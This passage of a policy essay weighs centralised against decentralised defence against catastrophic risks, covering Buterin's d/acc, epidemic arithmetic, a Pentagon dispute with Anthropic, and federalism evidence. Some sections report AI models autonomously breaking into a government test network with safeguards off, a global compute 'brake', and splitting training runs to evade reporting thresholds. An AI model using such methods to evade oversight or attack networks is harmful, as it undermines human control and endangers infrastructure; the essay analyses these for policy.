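The experts thus considered the two dangers about equally serious, since the difference between 18 and 21 per cent is well within the margin of error. The survey is good evidence that fear of concentrated power is common among people who study AI risks, but much weaker evidence that the real chance of a catastrophe is close to 18 per cent. The confidence interval shows only how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such a survey may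 be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do.

The results also depend heavily on how the risks were defined. "Power centralisation" included a widening gap between rich and poor, so an expert could have given it a high rating without expecting a dictatorship. A risk that caused a loss of 100 billion dollars, about 0.1 per cent of a year's world output, fell into the same category as permanent authoritarian rule. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

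The study also doesn't show whether a stronger central authority would make people safer. To find out, researchers would have to estimate how much a given authority would reduce the danger from weapons and how much it would increase the danger from concentrated power.

### Whether people could live with a monopoly

Some people accept most of these dangers and still think a monopoly on the most capable AI is the better choice. Felix tentatively argues for this in a forum essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* He expects advanced AI to make possible cheap weapons that nobody can defend against. Training a given AI system also becomes cheaper every year, so the number of people who could build such weapons would keep growing. He therefore thinks some central authority must develop advanced AI first and keep everyone else from building dangerous systems.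 He expects this authority would probably be the United States and China acting together.

The essay argues that most people might still live well, because AI could make a comfortable life very cheap to provide. World output is now a little over 100 trillion dollars a year. If it grew to 100,000 trillion, giving each of 8 billion people 100,000 dollars a year would cost 0.8 per cent of it. If ten rulers each controlled a tenth of the economy, one generous ruler could support everybody with 8 per cent of his share.

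Felix also considers whether ruthless rulers would push the generous ones aside. He thinks the ruthless rulers might not dare to, because the generous ones would have terrible weapons too. He gives the example of North Korea, which the United States does not attack despite having far stronger conventional forces.

A reader replying below the essay argues that people's urge to dominate others is often stronger than their urge to help. In the reader's view, ordinary people gained political rights when firearms allowed a peasant to kill a knight. Their economic value had never protected them, since a slave can mine diamonds and remain a slave. The reader also draws a different lesson from the North Korean example, in which nuclear weapons protect the regime but its subjects have no comparable threat to use against it. The reader concludes that comfort without power would not last, so it is good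 for ordinary people to have cheap weapons that can harm the strong.

Felix's case for a monopoly depends on the premises of Bostrom's argument, especially that such weapons will be cheap and that no defence will work. Even if those premises are true, they support central control of a few dangerous capabilities, but they do not show that the people in control must be free from courts, elections and inspectors. Hadshar likewise rejects the idea that the only alternative to catastrophe is a benevolent dictatorship.

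The argument from abundance shows that rulers could be generous at little expense, but not that they or their successors would be. It also deals mainly with poverty, and a well-fed population could still suffer from a ruler's cruelty or mistakes and would have no way to remove him. If the rulers deter one another with weapons that nobody can defend against, the danger that justified the monopoly remains.

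The reply is right that people need some power of their own, but it is wrong to recommend dangerous weapons. If a million people could each kill billions, one of them would probably do it, whatever the government was like. The history of firearms also explains only part of why people have political rights. Workers helped to defeat Kapp by going on strike, and women won the vote in many countries without an armed revolt. People are much safer if they can refuse to cooperate and can remove their rulers than if they have to threaten to destroy them. But AI may weaken their ability to refuse.

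### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic began supplying its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions, but in early 2026 it refused to drop the last two, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control.

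The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a "veto power" over the department. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could expose the military to sabotage or spying. Or he might use emergency production powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

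The government argued that a private company must not decide how the military fights. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. On this view, elected representatives should set the limits by law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that commanders cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Anthropic's executives are also unelected and could change their terms for commercial reasons.

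Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and said that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and broken the law on supply chain risks. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, but it still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's public criticism. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier. Before her decision, Just Security had described the designation as a narrow purchasing power for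 a small set of sensitive systems, not a power to impose sanctions.

The department had also excluded Claude under a separate 2018 law, and Anthropic challenged that decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the exclusion. On 25 September the court upheld it, two to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

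On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

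The facts do not show Anthropic exercising unaccountable power over the military. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions. These limits also made the company a weak check on the state. It could make the disagreement public, but it could not stop the department from buying a similar system elsewhere.

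The penalty for refusing matters more than the refusal itself. A government that only changes suppliers when one refuses leaves other companies free to do the same. If it can also cut a company off from much of its other business, few will risk refusing. Lin's ruling protects that freedom to refuse, which is a check on the state, and the Washington ruling weakens it by leaving officials wide discretion over whom to distrust.

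If one company's AI were far better than any other, the company's refusal could actually stop a government from abusing the technology. But its executives would also have the veto that Hegseth objected to, and voters could not remove them.

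## Whether defence can be spread among many

If communities could protect themselves without a strong central authority, they could avoid the risks of creating one. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a way to do this in *d/acc* (2025), where "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants people to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones, and to prefer protection that needs no central controller.

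### What d/acc proposes

The "d" has several meanings, and Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes four from Buterin's first essay on the subject: defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. "Differential" means that the order of inventions matters. For example, people should have quick ways to make vaccines before anyone has an easy way to make new viruses.

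Buterin defends this combination by describing what goes wrong without each part. If people spread powerful technology but neglect defence, they constantly risk catastrophe, or a protector who takes power and keeps it. If they leave defence to a central authority, its mistakes become a danger. His example is the World Health Organization, which he complains took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. If people try to slow all technology down, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

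He distinguishes four kinds of defence. The table gives an example of each and shows what a community would still need from outside.

| Kind of defence | Threat | Example | Still needed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Invasion, blackouts, famine | Solar panels and batteries in every village | Factories that make the panels |
| Biological | Epidemics | Air filters in schools and offices | Laboratories that identify new viruses |
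| Cyber | Hacking | Software with a computer-checked proof that it lacks certain flaws | Experts who write and maintain it |
| Information | Fraud and false rumours | Community Notes | A platform that many people use |

Community Notes lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. A correction appears once people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful, so no official has to decide what is true. But X owns the system and could switch it off.

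None of these defences makes a community self-sufficient, but some make it much less dependent than others. A solar panel keeps working if its maker goes bankrupt or turns hostile, whereas a village on a national grid depends on it continuously.

### Mountains, islands and castles

Buterin also claims that, historically, places that are easy to defend have tended to be freer. His main example is Switzerland, protected by its mountains, and he says much the same of island states. He contrasts them with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. The reasoning is plausible, since a small community that can defend itself easily can refuse a stronger neighbour's demands, and its rulers have less excuse for a large army. Where attack is easy, Buterin expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest, much as Hobbes did. If he is right, better defensive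 technology could help flat countries stay free, as mountains helped Switzerland.

The examples are selective, however. Mountains kept foreign armies out, but they did not stop people from denying their own neighbours a say. North Korea is mountainous too, and it is a dictatorship. Even in Switzerland, the canton of Bern ruled the people of Vaud as subjects for more than 250 years, and women in Appenzell Innerrhoden could not vote on cantonal affairs until 1990, when the federal supreme court overruled the canton's male voters.

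A medieval lord in a castle could defy his king, but he could also defy his peasants. Buterin says he wants defence like that of the Swiss, not that of feudal lords, so he accepts that it matters who controls the defence. A castle protects whoever controls it, unlike an air filter, which protects everyone in the room. Strong defences would also make a tyrant harder for foreign armies to remove.

### Why fragmented power is harder to destroy

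A more general argument for spreading power, which does not depend on geography, is that if no group controls everything, no group can lose or seize everything. A country with one electricity grid and one control room loses its electricity when an attacker disables that room. If the same country has a hundred local grids that can each run alone, the attacker has to succeed a hundred times, and so does anyone who wants to hold the country to ransom. The local grids need spare equipment and are less efficient than a single grid.

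The parts also have to be independent in practice. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The airlines, banks and hospitals that owned them were separate organisations, but they had all installed the same program.

Dividing power protects best against threats that work only on a large scale, such as an army. It does not help when a small group can kill everybody, because each additional group then adds to the danger. Whether spreading a power makes people safer therefore depends largely on whether that power weakens when divided.

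### Growing economies of scale and mandated diffusion

Buterin gave another reason to spread power in *Balance of Power*, a December 2025 essay. He argued that economies of scale are growing, so whoever is ahead tends to pull further ahead. Suppose one company is twice as large as another and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the smaller one grows by 10 per cent. After ten years, the larger company is nearly five times the size of the smaller. Buterin had made a similar point about AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours, arguing that if every developer's AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth itself speeds up, even a small lead widens.

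He argued in December that the leaders used to be held back because large organisations were clumsy and their knowledge leaked as staff changed jobs and rivals copied products. Automation now makes them less clumsy, and companies sell products that customers can use but cannot inspect or change. He therefore wants governments to force knowledge and control to spread. His examples include the European Union's rule requiring a common charging socket, China's pressure on foreign companies to share technology with local partners, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

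Somebody has to issue such mandates. The European Union's rule binds 27 countries, so the EU acts as a central authority on that matter. Using a central authority to prevent concentrated power is not contradictory, but the programme then depends on a body that large companies may try to influence.

The harder problem is that diffusion also spreads dangerous abilities. Unlike a charging socket, a model that can break into computer networks can help criminals do harm. Buterin answers that d/acc makes a world of many powers safer because good defences spread along with everything else, but this works only if the defences arrive in time. A sensible mandate would therefore start with defensive tools and hold back whatever people cannot yet defend against, and somebody would again have to decide what belongs in each group.

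### An outbreak that imperfect measures can stop

Disease is the strongest case for d/acc, because protection does not have to be perfect. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042, when filters already clean the air in most buildings and pocket devices detect the new virus. In his scenario, about 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over in two months.

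The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each infected person would infect 3 others if nobody took precautions, and filters cut that by half. Suppose also that 60 per cent of people follow the advice and pass on only a third as many infections as they otherwise would. Their caution cuts the remaining transmission by 0.6 × 2/3, or 40 per cent. The number of people whom each infected person infects is then

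3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

Together the measures cut transmission by 70 per cent. A hundred infected people then infect 90 others, who infect 81, and so on until the outbreak dies out after reaching about 1,000 people, including the first hundred. Neither measure is close to perfect or requires the power to confine anyone.

But 70 per cent is only just enough. If each infected person would infect R others without precautions, the measures must cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/R, which is two thirds when R is 3. Small changes can push the average number of people each case infects above 1, and then the outbreak grows.

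| What changes | People infected by each infected person |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 |
| 40% of people follow the advice instead of 60% | 1.1 |
| Filters cut transmission by 40% instead of 50% | 1.08 |
| The virus is twice as contagious (R = 6) | 1.8 |
| The virus is six times as contagious (R = 18) | 5.4 |

At a rate of 1.8, a hundred infections lead to about 36,000 new ones in the tenth round. The last row matches the worst case Buterin has described, a plague that has a long incubation period and kills 45 per cent of those it infects. Measures would have to cut its transmission by more than 94 per cent. He relies on early warning to make this possible, for example by testing sewage for unusual viruses. He wants many independent groups to do the testing, so that no government could hide an outbreak. Starting early matters even when the measures work, because if 100,000 people are already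 infected when they begin, a further 900,000 will catch the disease at a rate of 0.9.

An average can also hide one community's weak defences. If one of two equal-sized towns cuts transmission by 90 per cent and the other by 50, the average cut is 70 per cent. If people mix freely between the towns, the outbreak dies out as before. But if nine out of ten contacts stay within each town, each infection leads on average to about 1.35 others, and the outbreak grows because the town with the smaller reduction can sustain it alone.

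The careful town still benefits greatly from its own efforts. Each infection that a visitor brings in leads to only about 0.4 further infections there before the chain dies out. Local protection can thus work even when a neighbour fails, although the town has to keep it up for as long as infections keep arriving. The town is much better off than the low island ringed by dikes.

### Several diseases at once, and weapons without a defence

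An attacker might release ten diseases instead of one. If a town has a 90 per cent chance of containing each, and the chances are independent, it has a 35 per cent chance of containing all ten. Air filters help because they work against any airborne virus, including one that nobody has identified, whereas tests and vaccines have to be made for each disease. But a clever attacker would choose diseases that spread through food, water or insects, which filters would not stop.

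Nuclear weapons are a much harder case, because the main defence against them is the threat of retaliation. Spreading that kind of defence would mean giving small communities nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that each nuclear-armed government has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of launching by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken launch would then be about 0.9 per cent a year with today's nine nuclear-armed governments, and about 18 per cent with 200.

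Buterin's proposals for physical defence are more modest. He thinks that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from the collapse of supply chains, not from blasts and radiation. Villages with their own electricity, food and communications would therefore save many lives if prevention failed, but they could not save a city under attack or make the war less likely.

### Whether attackers always have the advantage

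A common objection to defence in general is that an attacker needs only one gap, so defenders must close them all. If a network has 100 entry points and each has a 99 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all hold is 37 per cent. Small communities seem worst off, because they have fewer experts to look for gaps.

But getting in is usually only the start of an attack. An intruder may still have to steal passwords, move between machines and copy files, and defenders can stop the attack by noticing any of these steps. If an attack takes ten steps and defenders have a 20 per cent chance of noticing each, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 11 per cent of the time. This reverses the original objection, since the attacker has to go unnoticed at every step.

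Defenders can also limit the damage from a single gap. If the hospital, the waterworks and the town hall run separate networks, someone who breaks into one does not gain access to the others. And when one town finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maker can send the fix to the thousands of places that use it.

Each of these replies depends on a condition: somebody must be watching the network, the systems must really be separate, or the towns must install repairs promptly. The replies are weakest against an attack that is over in one step. Once an infectious disease has escaped, most of the work remains even after someone notices it.

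### Evidence from computer networks in 2026

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used ready-made programs that search faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply than people can. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency judged that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The programs were also easy to detect, although future ones may not be.

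The second finding came a week later. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest test network that the institute, a British government body, had built. They succeeded in every completed run without human help, and nobody had planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network followed many security best practices and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed its design. A run with the newer model typically took about 15 hours and cost about $168.

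The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the newer model a head start. Anyone using the public version would first have to get past its safeguards.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different attackers. Many of the criminals used cheap, freely available models, whereas the institute tested some of the most capable ones. The first finding is encouraging for a local hospital or council, which can install updates, protect its passwords and close connections it doesn't need without anyone's permission. These steps would stop most current attacks. The second finding suggests that they won't keep an unmonitored network safe once criminals have models as good as those the institute tested.

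KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the test the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security patches within hours. A council with one technician can reduce its exposure, but it will struggle to install patches that quickly. It would need automatic updates from its suppliers, and probably a monitoring service shared with other councils.

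The low price of the attack could also help defenders. A council could spend 168 dollars to test its own network with the same model, then fix the weaknesses it finds before a criminal exploits them. The developer would have to let the council use the model without the usual safeguards, and the council would still have to pay for the repairs. A few companies and governments decide who gets this access, so local defenders depend on them even if they run everything else themselves. Martin also reports that David Chismon of the NCSC warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

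### Who pays and who coordinates

Even when each community runs its own defences, the parts they share invite free-riding. Nobody earns much from giving away a vaccine recipe or maintaining a small program that thousands of other programs depend on. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) criticises British organisations for buying "tech on the cheap" and leaving themselves exposed.

A government can pay for defence and leave most of the work to others. Galbraith (2026) reports in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that Britain is spending £130 million on two programmes, NERV and Cyber Shield, that aim to expose risks in its infrastructure. Finding a weakness in a waterworks is useful only if its operators then repair it, so the success of such programmes depends on the people who carry them out.

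Buterin would rather spread the decisions about money as well. One method he has helped to develop is quadratic funding, in which people donate to projects they value and a common fund adds to their gifts. A project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on ends up with

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If nine people give 1 dollar each, the project gets 81 dollars, of which the common fund pays 72, whereas the fund adds nothing to a single gift of 9 dollars. The method rewards projects that benefit many people and gives each of them a reason to contribute. However, a cheat can exploit it by splitting 9 dollars among nine false names, so somebody has to check identities. Somebody also has to fill the common fund. Buterin concedes that in practice the method has become a popularity contest, in which well-known projects win money and obscure but essential ones do not. He is now trying a method in which jurors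 compare pairs of projects and AI models extend those judgements to projects the jurors did not see.

Decentralised groups find it harder to deal with harm than to reward good work. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin recalls suggesting that donors should also be able to pay to reduce a project's funding, an idea many people hated. He concluded that decentralised groups often respond badly to harms, as in mob justice, and that even democratic organisations tend to leave such decisions to a central board. This is a serious limit on d/acc, because defence includes deciding whom to quarantine and whom to arrest, which is much more dangerous to leave to a crowd than funding air filters.

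### Advanced AI and an emergency brake

AI safety researchers raised the objection that Buterin found most compelling. Filters, vaccines and secure software may take decades to spread, but AI far more capable than people could arrive within a few years. If so, speeding up defence would not be enough, and people would also have to slow down the most dangerous AI.

Buterin offers two answers. The milder one is legal liability, which would make people pay for the damage their AI does. He would consider extending it beyond users and developers to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give every company and hospital a reason to secure its systems. But the threat of lawsuits cannot deter someone who wants to destroy civilisation, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that kills millions. Buterin acknowledges that liability would not restrain armed forces either.

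If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Large AI chips would run only if they received a signature every week from each of three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not stop one country's chips and let another's run. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

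This would be a central authority limited to one matter and enforced through the hardware. It could not read anyone's messages, favour one army or tell a laboratory what to study. But any one of the three bodies could stop the world's large AI systems by refusing to sign, and a faction that controlled one body could use that threat to demand concessions. Chip makers everywhere would also have to take part. Even Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, therefore accepts that some dangers might call for a shared power to halt AI systems, though he treats it as a way to buy time. He expects that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

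### Training AI across scattered computers

Such a brake works best if advanced AI needs large data centres. These are easy to find because the biggest training runs use more than 100 megawatts, enough for around 80,000 households. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, examine how this might change and distinguish two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates several distant data centres, so a government still knows whom to order to stop. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and no central body coordinates them.

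Both usually rely on the same method. Each group of computers trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and from time to time the groups combine what their copies have learned. This used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods can reduce the communication by a factor of about 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), was trained this way on computers on several continents, which combined their results only once every 38 minutes.

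In a fully decentralised network for training AI, a new computer could join without anyone's approval, and the other members would check its work with cryptographic proofs. If some computers dropped out, the rest would reorganise and carry on. A government could shut down a hundred members without stopping the training. The fragmentation that protects a community from attack would therefore also make a dangerous AI project hard for the police to stop.

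Scattered training could also help a single developer avoid rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing. If the developer splits a training run of twice the legal threshold equally among four cloud companies, each company sees a job of half the threshold and has no reason to report it. Kryś and colleagues think such splitting is hard to detect unless the companies share information.

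Kryś and colleagues also see advantages in decentralised training. It could let people build capable models without relying on a few large companies, and it could let hospitals and other owners of private data contribute to a model without handing the data over. They take no position on whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

In mid-2025 no network was yet fully decentralised, and the models these projects produced performed worse than others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues expected large companies to stay ahead, because scattered training still needs a great deal of computing power and those companies can adopt the same methods. If they do stay ahead, governments will still be able to find and stop the most powerful training runs, but less capable projects could escape them. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a less advanced model can do and whether communities have good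 defences in place by the time it appears.

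## Which tasks of defence conflict with local self-government

Some tasks of defence threaten local self-government much more than others. A town can filter the air in its schools without anybody's permission, but it cannot close a carelessly run laboratory in the next valley. For each task, we need to compare what a community gives up if a central authority takes it over with what everyone else risks if it doesn't.

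### Oates's theorem and spillovers

Wallace Oates gave the classic argument for local choice in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralisation theorem compares two arrangements. In one, each community chooses the amount of a public service that suits its own residents. In the other, a centre provides the same amount everywhere. Local choice is at least as good if two conditions hold:

- The service benefits only the community that provides it.
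- The centre could not provide it more cheaply.

If the communities also want different amounts, local choice is strictly better.

Suppose two towns hire flood wardens. After wages, x wardens are worth 4x − x²/2 to a town on a hill and 8x − x²/2 to a town by the river. The hill town does best with 4 wardens and the river town with 8, for gains of 8 and 32, or 40 together. If a central authority must give both towns the same number, its best choice is 6 each, and the total gain falls to 36.

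Now suppose each warden also gives the other town a benefit of s, perhaps by keeping a shared road open. Each town still hires only for itself, so the total with local choice is 40 + 12s. A centre that counts both towns' benefits would give each town 6 + s wardens, for a total of (6 + s)². The centre does better when s is greater than 2.

A third possibility is that each town pays the other s for every warden the other hires. The towns then choose 4 + s and 8 + s wardens, and the payments only move money between them.

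| Benefit to the other town (s) | Each town chooses alone | Same number everywhere | Towns choose and pay each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 49 | 53 |
| 3 | 76 | 81 | 85 |

Spillovers can overturn the theorem, but the best response in this example is a payment, which leaves the towns in charge of their own wardens. The payment works only if somebody knows roughly how large s is and the neighbours are willing to pay. It also fails if a town refuses the money, which is a minor problem with flood wardens but a serious one with a dike, where a single gap can flood every town.

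The comparison with a uniform service is also a little unfair to central authorities, which often treat regions differently. A central government that knew what each town wanted could match the last column. The case for local choice then depends on whether a distant government would know the towns' wishes and respect them. These differences in what people want also limit how large a country should be.

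### What subsidiarity leaves open

Subsidiarity is the rule that a task belongs to the smallest unit able to do it well. Pope Pius XI stated it in a well-known form in 1931, and the European Union's founding treaty contains a version. Where the Union shares a power with its member states, it may act only if they cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better.

Almost everyone in the dispute over central defence can accept this rule, because the words "able to do it well" leave the main question unanswered. Suppose a town inspects its own laboratory so carefully that the chance of a leak over ten years is only 1 per cent, and its residents may reasonably think it does the job well. If a hundred towns each have such a laboratory, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in that time is 63 per cent. Each town can decide for itself whether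 1 per cent is acceptable if a leak would kill only its own residents. But if a leak would start a pandemic, the towns are doing the job badly even though each is careful.

Someone also has to judge whether a local unit can carry out a task. Both the centre and the unit have an interest in the answer, since the centre could claim every task and a negligent town would keep the task it neglects. In the European Union, national parliaments with a third of the votes can make the Commission reconsider most kinds of proposal but cannot make it withdraw one, and the Union's own court makes the final judgement.

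### Setting rules

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic-engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents studied the risks, and in 1977 the city let the work go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the national guidelines. If every city had been required to follow the national guidelines exactly, the residents would have lost that choice, and nobody outside Cambridge would have been safer.

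Most of the conflict over rules disappears if the central authority sets minimum standards that communities may exceed. Communities then lose only the freedom to be laxer than the minimum, and when the danger is a pandemic, using that freedom mostly means exposing other people to risk.

Strict local rules can affect people elsewhere too. If Cambridge had banned the research permanently, people elsewhere might have waited longer for the medicines that came out of it. A large state's rules can also bind people who never voted for them, when companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make a separate product for each state. These harms rarely threaten anyone's survival.

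### Paying, and duties without money

When the centre collects the money for defence, a community loses part of its budget and some of its independence, because the centre can attach conditions when it spends the money. Without central collection, some communities leave others to pay. But the centre can collect the money and still let communities do the work.

A government can also do the reverse and hand down tasks without the money to carry them out. *Decentralisation, unfunded mandates, and the regional response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Rodríguez-Pose and Vidal-Bover, 2023) tests whether such "unfunded mandates" affected excess mortality in 445 regions of 26 OECD countries in 2020 and 2021. The study calculates excess mortality by comparing each week's deaths with the average for the same week in 2015–19.

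They measured a region's money by its government's spending per head, and its powers by an index of regional authority. They put both on a common scale and subtracted the money score from the powers score. A large positive gap meant that a region had much more authority than money, compared with other regions.

In separate analyses of money and powers, regions with more of either had fewer excess deaths. Once the gap between the two was included, neither made a clear difference, but regions with a larger gap had more excess deaths. The analyses allowed for income, education, air pollution, travel between regions and the quality of national government, among other things. In the first half of 2020 none of the three measures mattered. The gap began to matter in the second half, when regions had had time to learn but some could not afford to act on what they had learned.

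Because the gap is the difference between a region's powers and its money, a region whose money increases while its gap stays the same must also have gained powers. The result therefore means that giving a region more of both made no clear difference, not that money and powers were unimportant. Powers without money were associated with more deaths, and money without extra powers with fewer. The gap also can't show whether a government imposed a duty and refused to pay for it, or whether a region with wide powers chose to spend little. Even so, the study is a useful warning to both sides that a centre can cause harm by delegating a task as well as by taking it over.

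### Detecting danger

Some kinds of detection barely conflict with local self-government. If a town shares its river gauge readings or tests its sewage for unusual viruses, other communities get a warning and the town loses no power it would want to keep.

Reporting a threat can harm the community that reports it. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly told the world about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and dozens of countries responded by banning travel from southern Africa. A community that expects such treatment has a good reason to keep quiet, and if it does, others lose days or weeks of warning. Outsiders could reduce this conflict by promising to compensate whoever reports first, since they would gain more from the early warning than they lost on the payment.

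Searching for deliberate plots is harder to reconcile with self-government, because the people who most need watching will not report themselves. Inspectors need a right to enter a community against its wishes, and they will learn a great deal about innocent people.

### Deciding, and what the pandemic showed

A community can lose its say to a central authority when it has the most at stake, as could happen to the farmers whose valley the river board would flood. But communities that decide separately may act too late or undo one another's efforts. If one region closes its bars, for example, its residents may drive to bars in the next region.

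The best-known comparisons from the pandemic give conflicting results on whether coordinated decisions save lives. One covered up to 113 countries and counted reported Covid deaths per head up to September 2020, December 2020 and June 2021. Federal countries had more deaths per head, but the difference was only marginally significant. On a finer measure of regional authority, available for fewer countries, decentralised countries also had more deaths per head at first, but the difference shrank and was no longer significant by June 2021.

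Centralised political parties made a more consistent difference. The researchers scored each country on how evenly its parties drew votes from different districts. Where parties were more national by this measure, fewer people died at all three dates. A plausible reason is that a party that needs votes everywhere has to care about spillovers between regions, and its leaders can put pressure on their own regional politicians. If so, regions can coordinate without giving up any legal powers. But the result might also reflect something else about countries with national parties, such as greater trust between regions.

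A comparison of 25 European countries came to a different conclusion about federal states. Federal and highly decentralised countries had fewer deaths per head than centralised ones, but they were also richer. Once the researcher allowed for income, neither a country's structure nor how it divided decisions during the pandemic made a clear difference to the death rate.

Several things explain the disagreement:

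- **Which countries count as federal.** The worldwide comparison includes the United States, Brazil and India, where regional governments acted with little national coordination. Europe's four federal states are Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Belgium, all of them rich.
- **How researchers count deaths.** The two comparisons of countries mainly used reported Covid deaths, which depend on testing and on honest records. The study of regions used excess deaths, which are harder to hide.
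- **What they mean by decentralised.** Austria is formally federal, but its national government took all the recorded decisions in the first wave. In Germany the regions took 97 per cent of them.

The European records also show that governments changed how much they centralised. Nearly all centralised some powers in the first wave, but none did in the third, when seven handed powers back or passed down new ones. Germany moved the other way, and by the third wave all its recorded decisions were national. These figures count every decision equally, so one national lockdown counts as much as a local order about masks.

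None of the three studies examines the tasks of defence separately. A country might do best by closing its borders centrally and leaving hospitals to the regions, but the data would show it only as somewhat decentralised. The evidence is therefore poor support for either the claim that federal countries cannot cope with an epidemic or the claim that they cope better. National competence seems to have mattered whatever the structure. In the study of 445 regions, fewer people died where the national government was more effective.

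### Acting, and Ukraine's merged municipalities

Rescue, shelter and repairs depend on people who know the place, so central control of them usually harms the community and does little for outsiders. Armies are different, because a town's soldiers may be more useful somewhere else. The war in Ukraine provides examples of both.

After 2014 Ukraine merged about 11,000 small local councils into 1,469 larger municipalities, called hromadas. The early mergers were voluntary, and the government completed the rest in 2020. The new municipalities kept 60 per cent of the income tax collected in their area and took over services such as schools and clinics. In the pandemic study's terms, they received powers and money together.

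When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many hromadas organised shelters, food, transport and evacuation without waiting for orders. In the southern town of Voznesensk, residents blocked streets and dug up the river bank to stop vehicles from crossing, while the army blew up the bridge and did most of the fighting. The Russian column retreated. In June 2022, Tymofii Brik and Jennifer Brick Murtazashvili argued in *Foreign Affairs* that decentralisation was a source of Ukraine's resilience because it had given people a stake in local governments that worked.

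The argument is plausible but hard to test. By 2022 the reform covered the whole country, leaving no unreformed municipalities for comparison. Better-organised places may also have merged first, so the reform might not explain a strong performance by the early mergers. Local officials in occupied towns are the hardest to survey. Ukraine's survival also owed much to its soldiers and to foreign weapons.

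Ukraine's army stayed under central command. The Territorial Defence Forces recruit locally, but they are a branch of the national armed forces, and they took command of the volunteer units that hromadas formed. Ukraine is therefore evidence for local action under central military command, but not evidence that local militias could have stopped the invasion alone.

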